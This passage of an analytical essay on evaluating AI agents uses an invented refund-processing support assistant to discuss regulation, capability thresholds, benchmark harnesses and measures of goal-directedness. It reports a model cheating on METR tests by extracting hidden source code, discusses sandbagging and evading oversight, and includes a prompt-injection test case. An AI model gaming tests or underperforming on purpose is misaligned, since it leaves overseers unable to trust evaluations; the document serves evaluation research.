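One of their nine categories, a customer-service agent that looks up order histories and processes refunds, is very similar to the support assistant. Transparency rules and data-protection law apply to such an agent, and it becomes high-risk if the company connects it to decisions about credit or insurance. If the retailer let the assistant decide which customers could pay in instalments, the assistant's legal category would change, even with the same model, harness and label.

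A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's safety chapter. Independent experts drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to those duties. The retailer isn't one of them, but the developer of its model may be. Companies that sign the Code agree to evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (features of its situation, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight). The chapter lists 14 kinds of capability, including offensive hacking, long-horizon planning, tool use and evading oversight. A company can evaluate a model for all 14 without deciding whether it is an agent.

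The Code requires signatories to define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and allows them to add propensities or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached, so signatories have to define a more serious level of risk in advance. They must also leave a safety margin for errors, including tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability.

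AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticises the common practice of comparing test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. Signatories of the Code must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. This is an improvement because the ability to write a convincing refund request, for example, can be harmless or expensive depending on who uses the system and what it is connected to.

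### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has "High" capability in one of these areas if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. According to the forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology or cybersecurity triggers security controls and safeguards against misuse, while High capability in self-improvement triggers only security controls. The 2025 framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical capability. Long-range autonomy, which comes closest to agency, had no threshold because OpenAI was still working on threat models and tests for it.

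On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, "with the right tools and access", find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. The finding concerns ability, access and independence from human guidance, so OpenAI did not need to decide whether Astra has goals. Such designations affect who may use a model. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the thresholds may change.

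Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

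Testing one model can't settle whether Anthropic's capability threshold has been met, because the pace of research depends on staff, computers and several models at once. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the pace itself and found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The retailer's case is easier to test, because an evaluator can directly observe whether the assistant pays out more than $50 without approval.

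### A proposal to regulate agency itself

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that regulators measure and limit agency directly. It argues that current benchmarks confuse agency with intelligence. A system that completes more tasks may be more intelligent, or it may only be more persistent or ask for help less often. If the danger comes from persistence and independence, regulators should limit those traits rather than capability, and a highly capable system could be acceptable in a sensitive setting as long as its agency was low.

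Boddy and Joseph measure agency along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of asking. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first one fails.

They propose to read these properties from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction in those numbers that goes with some property, such as persistence. Software can then shift the numbers along that direction:

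h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the direction for one of the three dimensions, and α is the size of the push. An operator picks a target between −1 and 1, and a controller adjusts α until a second probe gives that reading. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". The sliders build on work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find and adjust a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. If the readings were reliable, regulators could require tests before deployment, set different limits for different industries and impose an absolute ceiling, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

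If this worked, evaluators could make a system safer without making it less skilled, which capability tests alone cannot do. But Boddy and Joseph say the method still needs empirical validation. It's not obvious that persistence corresponds to one direction in a model the way a user's age might, or that a probe trained on one set of scenarios would still detect persistence in a complaints department. The retailer may also be unable to use the method, because a company that reaches its model through a developer's interface usually can't see or alter the residual stream.

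Even perfect sliders for flexibility, persistence and independence would do little to protect the refund account. An assistant with flexible preferences and little persistence might pay whoever complains most. Less independence would help, but the retailer can get that by lowering the refund amount above which staff must approve. The proposal is more convincing for systems that are dangerous because they resist correction. Even for those, Boddy and Joseph want tests of whether the system remains controllable under adversarial conditions, and an evaluator could run many of those tests without a theory of agency.

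### One model, several scores

Capability tests have a problem of their own, which is that the result depends on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that players have to figure out without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning effort:

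| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator who chose low effort and the Standard harness would have recorded 17.5% for Astra, which can reach 99.9%. If a regulator had set a threshold at 80%, Astra would have been below it at every level of effort in the Standard harness and above it at every level in the other. More effort doesn't always help, since Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

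ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both from the Standard harness.

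OpenAI had already complained about the benchmark's official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra support its point that memory settings matter a great deal.

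To decide on permissions, the evaluator needs to know what the system can do in the harness the retailer will use. It matters little which company's model performs better under equal conditions. The harness includes the assistant's notes file, so a test that starts every session with empty notes would understate how much the assistant can remember when customers use it.

Scoring can make as much difference as the harness. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.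 When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it counted cheating as success, the time horizon was over 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, because its tasks are mostly too short for a model this capable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published post. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers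 not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The same scoring problem can arise with the support assistant. Suppose it handles 100 test complaints, resolves 60 within policy, closes 25 with refunds that policy forbids and fails to resolve the other 15. Its success rate is 60% if forbidden refunds count as failures and 85% if they count as successes. If the evaluator discards them, the rate is 60 out of 75, or 80%. A manager who wants to know how well the assistant does its job should use the 60%. An evaluator deciding whether to let the assistant issue refunds should look at the 25 forbidden refunds, which the 80% figure leaves out.

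### A test plan for the support assistant

The evaluator wants to know how the assistant could wrongly pay out money under its current permissions, and how much. The tests run on a copy of the shop with invented customers, orders and money.

| Kind of task | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaint | A parcel is ten days late | A refund that policy forbids, or no refund where policy grants one |
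| Dishonest customer | A customer denies receiving a parcel that the carrier delivered | A refund despite the delivery record |
| Hidden instruction | A complaint contains text that imitates a notice from the retailer | The assistant follows it |
| Refund limit | The evaluator orders the assistant to refund $200 without staff | Unapproved payments on one order total more than $50 |
| Notes | On Monday a customer invents a policy and the assistant writes it down | On Thursday the assistant applies it to someone else |

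In the refund-limit task, the evaluator gives the assistant its goal because the task tests whether it can get past the limit at all. Evaluators need a different kind of test to measure propensity, which is whether the assistant would try unasked.

The assistant should have the same four tools, $50 limit and notes file during testing as it has in service. The Code's safety chapter likewise requires signatories' tests to match a model's expected use, including its harness and tools. If the retailer plans to add the address-change tool, the evaluator should run a second set of tests that includes it.

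The support assistant should be tested with a notes file that already contains several weeks of simulated complaints. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agentic systems cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if their behaviour drifts untraceably in operation. The support assistant isn't high-risk in the legal sense, but if its notes gradually change its behaviour, a test with a fresh file will soon be out of date.

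The evaluator must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the assistant's best performance. Under the Code, signatories must at least match the people who might realistically misuse the model. For the assistant, such a person is a patient fraudster who has several accounts and swaps tips with others. Someone who knows refund fraud should therefore write the dishonest complaints, and the model should run at the highest reasoning effort the retailer might use. Developers may also have to fine-tune a model, or train it further on chosen examples, to see what it could do, but the retailer can skip this because customers cannot retrain the assistant.

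A single test will probably miss a trick that works 2% of the time. The chance that the trick works at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is about 10% for five attempts and 64% for fifty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions that developers use "pass@5", which counts a success if any of five attempts works, in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts would be too few here, because a fraudster can write to customer service every day.

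The evaluator should fix the stopping rule before the tests begin. One reasonable rule is to stop a series as soon as the assistant gets past the $50 limit, repair the fault and restart the series from zero. Otherwise, the series ends after 300 independent attempts without a wrong payment. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean series is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower than 1%. This evidence covers only the kinds of trick in the series, and 300 rewordings of one lie do not count as 300 independent attempts. If the week set aside for testing runs out before a series is complete, the evaluator should record it as unfinished rather than passed.

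A retailer could cheat by restarting the series after repairs that change nothing important. Even with a true failure rate of 1%, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one clean series in ten. The record should therefore include every series and what the engineers changed after each failure.

### What tests cost and what they take for granted

Thorough testing takes time and money. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and test methods. Testing one model on one benchmark cost about $359,000 across the twelve combinations of harness and effort in ARC Prize's table. Safeguards cost money after the tests too, and Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Testing the most capable models can also be risky, a concern that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) raises about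 work inside the company. Nobody would follow a rule that required all of this for every spell-checker.

An evaluator who ignores labels can still test some systems more than others, based on the actions each system can take and the losses those actions could cause. The Code allows lighter evaluations at intermediate points in a model's life, and it waives independent external evaluation for models that are no riskier than one already assessed. The support assistant may need a week of testing, while a program that only drafts replies for staff to read may need an afternoon. Whether another test is worth running depends on what the retailer would do differently after seeing the result.

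One weakness of sorting systems by access is that a capable system may exceed the access its operators meant to give it. METR had not intended GPT-5.6 Sol to see the hidden source code. An evaluator should therefore check, at least briefly, whether the restrictions hold before using them as a reason to test less.

A more philosophical objection is that nobody can choose tests without assuming something about agency. An evaluator who suspects that the assistant can plan might look for refunds split across several sessions, while one who thinks of it as a tool might only check whether it reads order numbers correctly. Evaluators can reduce this dependence by listing possible harmful results and working out which combinations of tool calls would produce each one, which requires no view about what goes on inside the system.

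Guesses about what the assistant might be trying to achieve will still influence which sequences of tool calls people test, because nobody can try them all. With four tools, there are 340 sequences of one to four calls and more than a million of exactly ten, even before the evaluator varies what the customer writes. The Code's requirement of open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour, partly addresses this. METR's definition of cheating also helps because it refers only to what the model does in the test, so people who disagree about whether the model has goals can still agree on when it cheated.

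The question of agency is harder to avoid when a test finds nothing, because the system might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. If the assistant makes a forbidden refund, the evaluator knows it can, without taking a view on agency. If it makes none in 300 attempts, the evaluator has to assume it was trying in order to conclude that it probably can't. That assumption is safe for a spell-checker but less safe for a system that may have goals and may recognise a test. Signatories of the Code must use methods that reduce the risk of such deception, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Sandbagging seems unlikely for the support assistant, but it is easy to guard against. The evaluator can compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with how it handles real complaints, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

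Capability tests are most useful when they show that a system cannot do something, because its propensities then matter much less. METR focused on capability for this reason. It judged capability to be the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models, but expects models' alignment with human intentions to matter more as they improve. For small refunds, the support assistant's propensities already matter more than its capability. The retailer gave it a tool that can pay $50 to the wrong person, so no test is needed to show that it can. It is still uncertain how often it would do so and under what circumstances.

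## Judging from behaviour whether the system pursues goals

In the invented test of 100 complaints, the support assistant closed 25 with refunds that policy forbids. The evaluator knows that it can break policy, but not whether it was steering towards closed tickets, misreading the policy or repeating what usually follows an angry message. The cause affects what the assistant will do next. If it misread the policy, a clearer instruction may fix the problem, but if it steers towards closed tickets, it may find another way to close them once the retailer blocks forbidden refunds.

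### Capability and propensity

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, argue that researchers cannot explain or predict the behaviour of an AI system, especially an agent, from its capabilities alone, and should also measure its propensities. More capability normally improves a system's chance of success, but too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. An assistant that is too reluctant to give refunds turns away customers with valid claims, and one that is too willing pays people without valid claims.

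Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this as a formula. They place a system's propensity θ on a scale and give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, between which the system will probably succeed:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A rescales the curve so that its peak is 1. The chance of success is about 50% at either limit. If b₂ goes to infinity, the upper limit disappears and the formula becomes the standard one for capabilities. If a late parcel calls for a readiness to refund between −1 and +2, an assistant at +3 would often pay a refund when it should have traced the parcel.

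Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to shift six families of language models in either direction on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Propensities estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. This is encouraging, although a tendency that researchers induced with a prompt may be easier to detect than one that nobody intended.

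Romero and colleagues' test battery extends the method to 28 propensities, including conscientiousness and need for power. One language model wrote the questions, and another rated each question's limits without seeing the intended limits. The ratings matched the intended limits exactly on 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. This comparison checks the questions and doesn't measure any AI system's propensities. The field is young, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

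The 28 propensities do not include goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing a particular goal explains a system's behaviour. Researchers have developed separate measures for it.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea that an observer can explain a system mechanically or by its goals. They describe a "device" by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. Any system fits both descriptions to some extent, so they compare how well each one predicts what the system does. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability:

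P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

This version gives the two explanations equal prior probabilities of 50%.

Their demonstration uses a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rulebooks assigning a move to every situation. The calculation averages over all of them and allows for occasional slips. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons. It makes a best move towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over the balloons and the values of ε.

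The table gives the results. "Surprise" is −ln of the probability that an explanation assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Surprise as device | Surprise as agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Near 0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Near 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Near 1 |
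| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Near 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Near 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

Most of these verdicts seem right. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the wall-following triangle's path much better than any of the four goals, even though someone might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The triangle that took the long way round still counts as an agent, because rules that look one cell ahead would hardly ever have led it to that balloon.

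The verdicts also depend on which explanations the observer allows. The calculation gives random movement a 92% probability of being a device only because there is no third option, and neither explanation predicts the movement well. The triangle that changed its target counts as an agent only if agents may change their goals. When Orseau and colleagues ruled that out, the surprise under the agent explanation rose to 92.14, compared with 64.49 under the device explanation. Allowing a richer class of devices could also change the verdicts, since a device could contain a whole program for planning routes to balloons.

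Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20°" are about equally simple. In their simulator, the experimenter sets the triangle's path. The results show that the formula sorts paths sensibly, but not that it can detect goals inside a machine.

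### A range for the support assistant

Nobody can average over every rulebook that a large language model might embody. An evaluator can still apply Bayes' rule to rough estimates. If p is the prior probability that the assistant is an agent, and its behaviour is L times as probable for an agent as for a tool, then

P(agent | behaviour) = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

Suppose the evaluator writes a set of lost-parcel complaints in which a quick $20 refund would close the ticket, but tracing the parcel would serve the customer better. The assistant usually pays the $20. The evaluator judges that this pattern had a 60% chance of appearing if the assistant steers towards closed tickets, and a 30% chance if it is a tool that repeats patterns from its training text. The behaviour is therefore twice as probable for an agent, so L = 2. Three colleagues accept that figure but start from different priors:

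| Prior | Calculation | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99) | About 2% |
| 5% | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) | About 10% |
| 11% | 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.89) | About 20% |

The evaluator has no good reason to prefer one colleague's prior, so the result to carry forward is a range of 2% to 20%.

More evidence could bring the colleagues' estimates closer together. After ten independent results, each twice as probable from an agent as from a non-agent, the most sceptical colleague would put the probability of agency at 91% and the least sceptical at 99%. Independent results are hard to get, though, because ten versions of the same complaint mostly repeat one piece of evidence.

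The range is also only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. Someone who started at 30%, as in an earlier example, would end at 46%. If the behaviour were four times as probable for an agent as for a system without goals, the three colleagues would end between 4% and 33%. I trust the 60% and 30% estimates of how probable the behaviour is least, since no one has a tested theory of how often a language model without goals takes a shortcut.

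The result also depends on the goal attributed to the agent, and "the assistant is an agent" is too loose a hypothesis to test until someone specifies that goal. Here, "agent" means a system that steers towards closed tickets. Suppose the evaluator lets it mean a system that steers towards either closed tickets or satisfied customers, with equal weight on each, and an assistant seeking satisfied customers would have shown the pattern only 10% of the time. The probability of the behaviour for an agent then falls to (60% + 10%)/2 = 35%, and L to about 1.2. The colleague who started at 11% would end at 13%, so the test would barely have changed that colleague's estimate.

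### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also build on Dennett, but they measure how goal-directed a system is instead of the probability that it belongs to a category. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices from a stated goal.

The observer first needs a model of how something with that goal would behave. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it would behave perfectly. For a single decision, their model picks option d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β · U(d, s)), where U is how well the option serves the goal and β is how reliably the system pursues it. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at high β the system almost always picks the best option. For a choice between n options,

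MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where π_β(d | s) is the probability that the model gave to the option the system actually chose.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also predicts the cheese with 80% probability. The average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, against ln ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So would a mouse that always avoided it, because its choices are just as predictable from the cheese. (The 0.19 isn't a probability, and has nothing to do with the 20% at the top of the assistant's range.)

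The same arithmetic suggests a better test for the support assistant. The evaluator writes complaints so that a refund closes the ticket fastest in half of them and a tracking link in the other half. If the assistant takes the faster option 80% of the time, its MEG for fast closure is 0.19. If it pays a refund 80% of the time whichever option is faster, its MEG is zero, because knowing the goal doesn't help predict what it will do. The original lost-parcel complaints could not distinguish these two behaviours, because a refund was always the faster option.

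MacDermott and colleagues prove that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. They also tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the player towards it. As they mixed more random moves into the player's policy, its score fell towards zero. Its score for the stated goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching a goal that is easy to reach is weak evidence that the player is pursuing it.

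MEG compares the goal with chance rather than with a simple rule, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to tell agents from tools. A ten-line program that always picked the faster option would score the full 0.69. The score also depends on what the evaluator measures. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. A score also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If most complaints in July concern damaged goods and most in December concern late parcels, the same assistant could score quite differently in the two months.

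### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A system may score badly on MEG because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the gap between the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal":

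GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of random choices, and R* is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly, if it fully uses the abilities it has.

Finding R* is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues used a text-based world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it could. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of around 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers it would have built if it had measured every block as carefully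 as that one, and compared these with its real towers. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks between two towers of similar height, build the towers despite interruptions, or do all of this together.

A study in March and April 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the measuring task and the combined one. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

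The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the model and not only about the task. A long conversation can also make a model perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, which means length doesn't explain the whole shortfall. However, the scores are out of date. The study also left out reasoning models, which a retailer would most likely use today, because they kept inventing the environment's replies.

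The method is fairly easy to apply to the support assistant, which resolved 60 of 100 complaints within policy. Suppose random choices would resolve 20, and separate tests of its ability to read tracking pages, apply the policy and write to customers imply that it could resolve 80. Its score is (60 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.67. The evaluator can also repeat the calculation for closed tickets. The assistant closed 85 complaints, including those closed with forbidden refunds. If random choices would close 45 and its abilities would let it close 95, the score is (85 − 45)/(95 − 45) = 0.8.

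The higher score for closed tickets is a reason to look further but weak evidence of a hidden goal. Everitt and colleagues tested only for the goal in the prompt, and they point out that training may have given a model other aims that compete with that goal, such as short answers or quick completion. An assistant that had learned to keep its answers short could look just like one with a goal of closing tickets.

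### Comparing actions with the model's own map

A system can also pursue its goal competently and fail because it has the facts wrong. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to identify such failures by looking inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal in mazes ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model saw the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time.

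The model's moves became less accurate in larger and more crowded mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task rather than to accidents of layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys lead to progress. If so, an evaluator who saw only those runs might conclude that the model had a goal of collecting keys, when an association from training explains its moves just as well.

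To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the content of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe got about 70% of the squares right. It usually placed the model's own position and the goal less than two squares from their true locations, so the decoded map was imprecise but usable. They then compared the model's mistakes with this map and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real maze were right for the decoded one, with a range from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on the maze.

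I read this as moderate evidence that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. The evidence is only moderate because there are just four possible moves, so an inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right by luck. Arghal and colleagues also did not show that the model uses the information they decoded. Its behaviour stayed the same when they changed the internal numbers at a single layer, and shifted only when they changed all the layers at once at particular points in the text.

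The retailer probably can't probe the assistant's model, but it can still use the idea. Suppose that in 10 of the 25 forbidden refunds, the tracking page had wrongly listed the parcel as lost. Those refunds would have been right if the page had been right, so they are weak evidence of what the assistant is steering towards. The evaluator should concentrate on the other 15.

### The case against objective measurement

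In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no method of this kind measures an objective property. They think a score shows only how well a system fits the formal model that somebody chose for it. Much of their case consists of variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse:

- **No Cheese.** The mouse may be looking for cheese, but there is none in the grid. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching.
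- **The Cheese-Craving Stone.** A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so doing its best looks the same as doing nothing.
- **The Black Hole Collector.** A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.
- **Two Mice.** Two mice want the same cheese, and the best move for each depends on what the other does. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell.

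Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could handle the stone and the black hole, because it takes account of what the system is able to do. The formula supports this. The stone gets the same result whatever it "tries", so R, R₀ and R* are all equal and its score is 0/0, which is undefined. The score is also undefined for the black hole and the missing cheese. This is the right answer, since these situations give no information about what anything wants. MEG instead gives zero, which is easy to misread as a finding that there is no goal, although MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that there is none.

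Two Mice poses a bigger problem. MacDermott and colleagues' approach assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about it, and Everitt and colleagues also tested their models alone. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that once two agents anticipate each other, the calculations require game theory and soon become too large to carry out. This matters for an assistant that handles refunds, because a fraudster watches what it does and adapts. The evaluator can avoid the problem by using customers who follow a script, but the score then applies only to those customers.

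Everitt's method doesn't resolve the objection I find strongest, which is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not want cheese it could only eat tomorrow. Offering it a choice between cheese and bread would separate some of these goals, but some finer distinction will always remain untested. Similarly, "closed tickets" could mean tickets marked as closed, customers who have stopped writing, or an empty queue by evening.

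Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and a probe that read the classifiers' raw weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues, who found usable information by reading a model's activity while it was doing a task. Rajcic and Søgaard's point that a system's goal can depend on its surroundings is harder to answer. If a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow, nothing inside it represents cheese, and whether cheese is its goal depends partly on which things around it are yellow.

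Their conclusion is milder than their title. They accept the measures as useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. For safety, they would rather observe systems in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals the systems pursue. The evaluator's copy of the shop, with its invented customers, is already such a simulation.

I agree that a score depends on the chosen goal and model. But as with the choice of frame, two evaluators who agree on the goal, the set of complaints and the comparison should get the same score for the same assistant.

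### What the evaluator can record

An entry that follows from the evidence might read: "The probability that the assistant steers towards closed tickets, rather than being a tool that repeats patterns from its training text, is 2% to 20%. The priors were 1% to 11%. The evidence is one set of lost-parcel complaints, twice as probable for an agent." The entry also needs the model version and the list of tools, as the agency profile does, and in this case the notes file.

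The test supports a 2% to 20% chance that the assistant steers towards closed tickets, but not the broader claim that there is a 2% to 20% chance that it is an agent. The test compared only two explanations of one pattern of refunds, and it left out every other goal the assistant might have. If the assistant is a borderline case, the range also doesn't settle whether the word "agent" applies to it. The narrower claim is still useful because further tests can prove it wrong. If the evaluator runs the complaints in which a tracking link is sometimes the faster way to close the ticket, and the assistant still pays refunds, the probability that it steers towards closed tickets should fall, even though the retailer loses just as much money.

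## What each mistake costs

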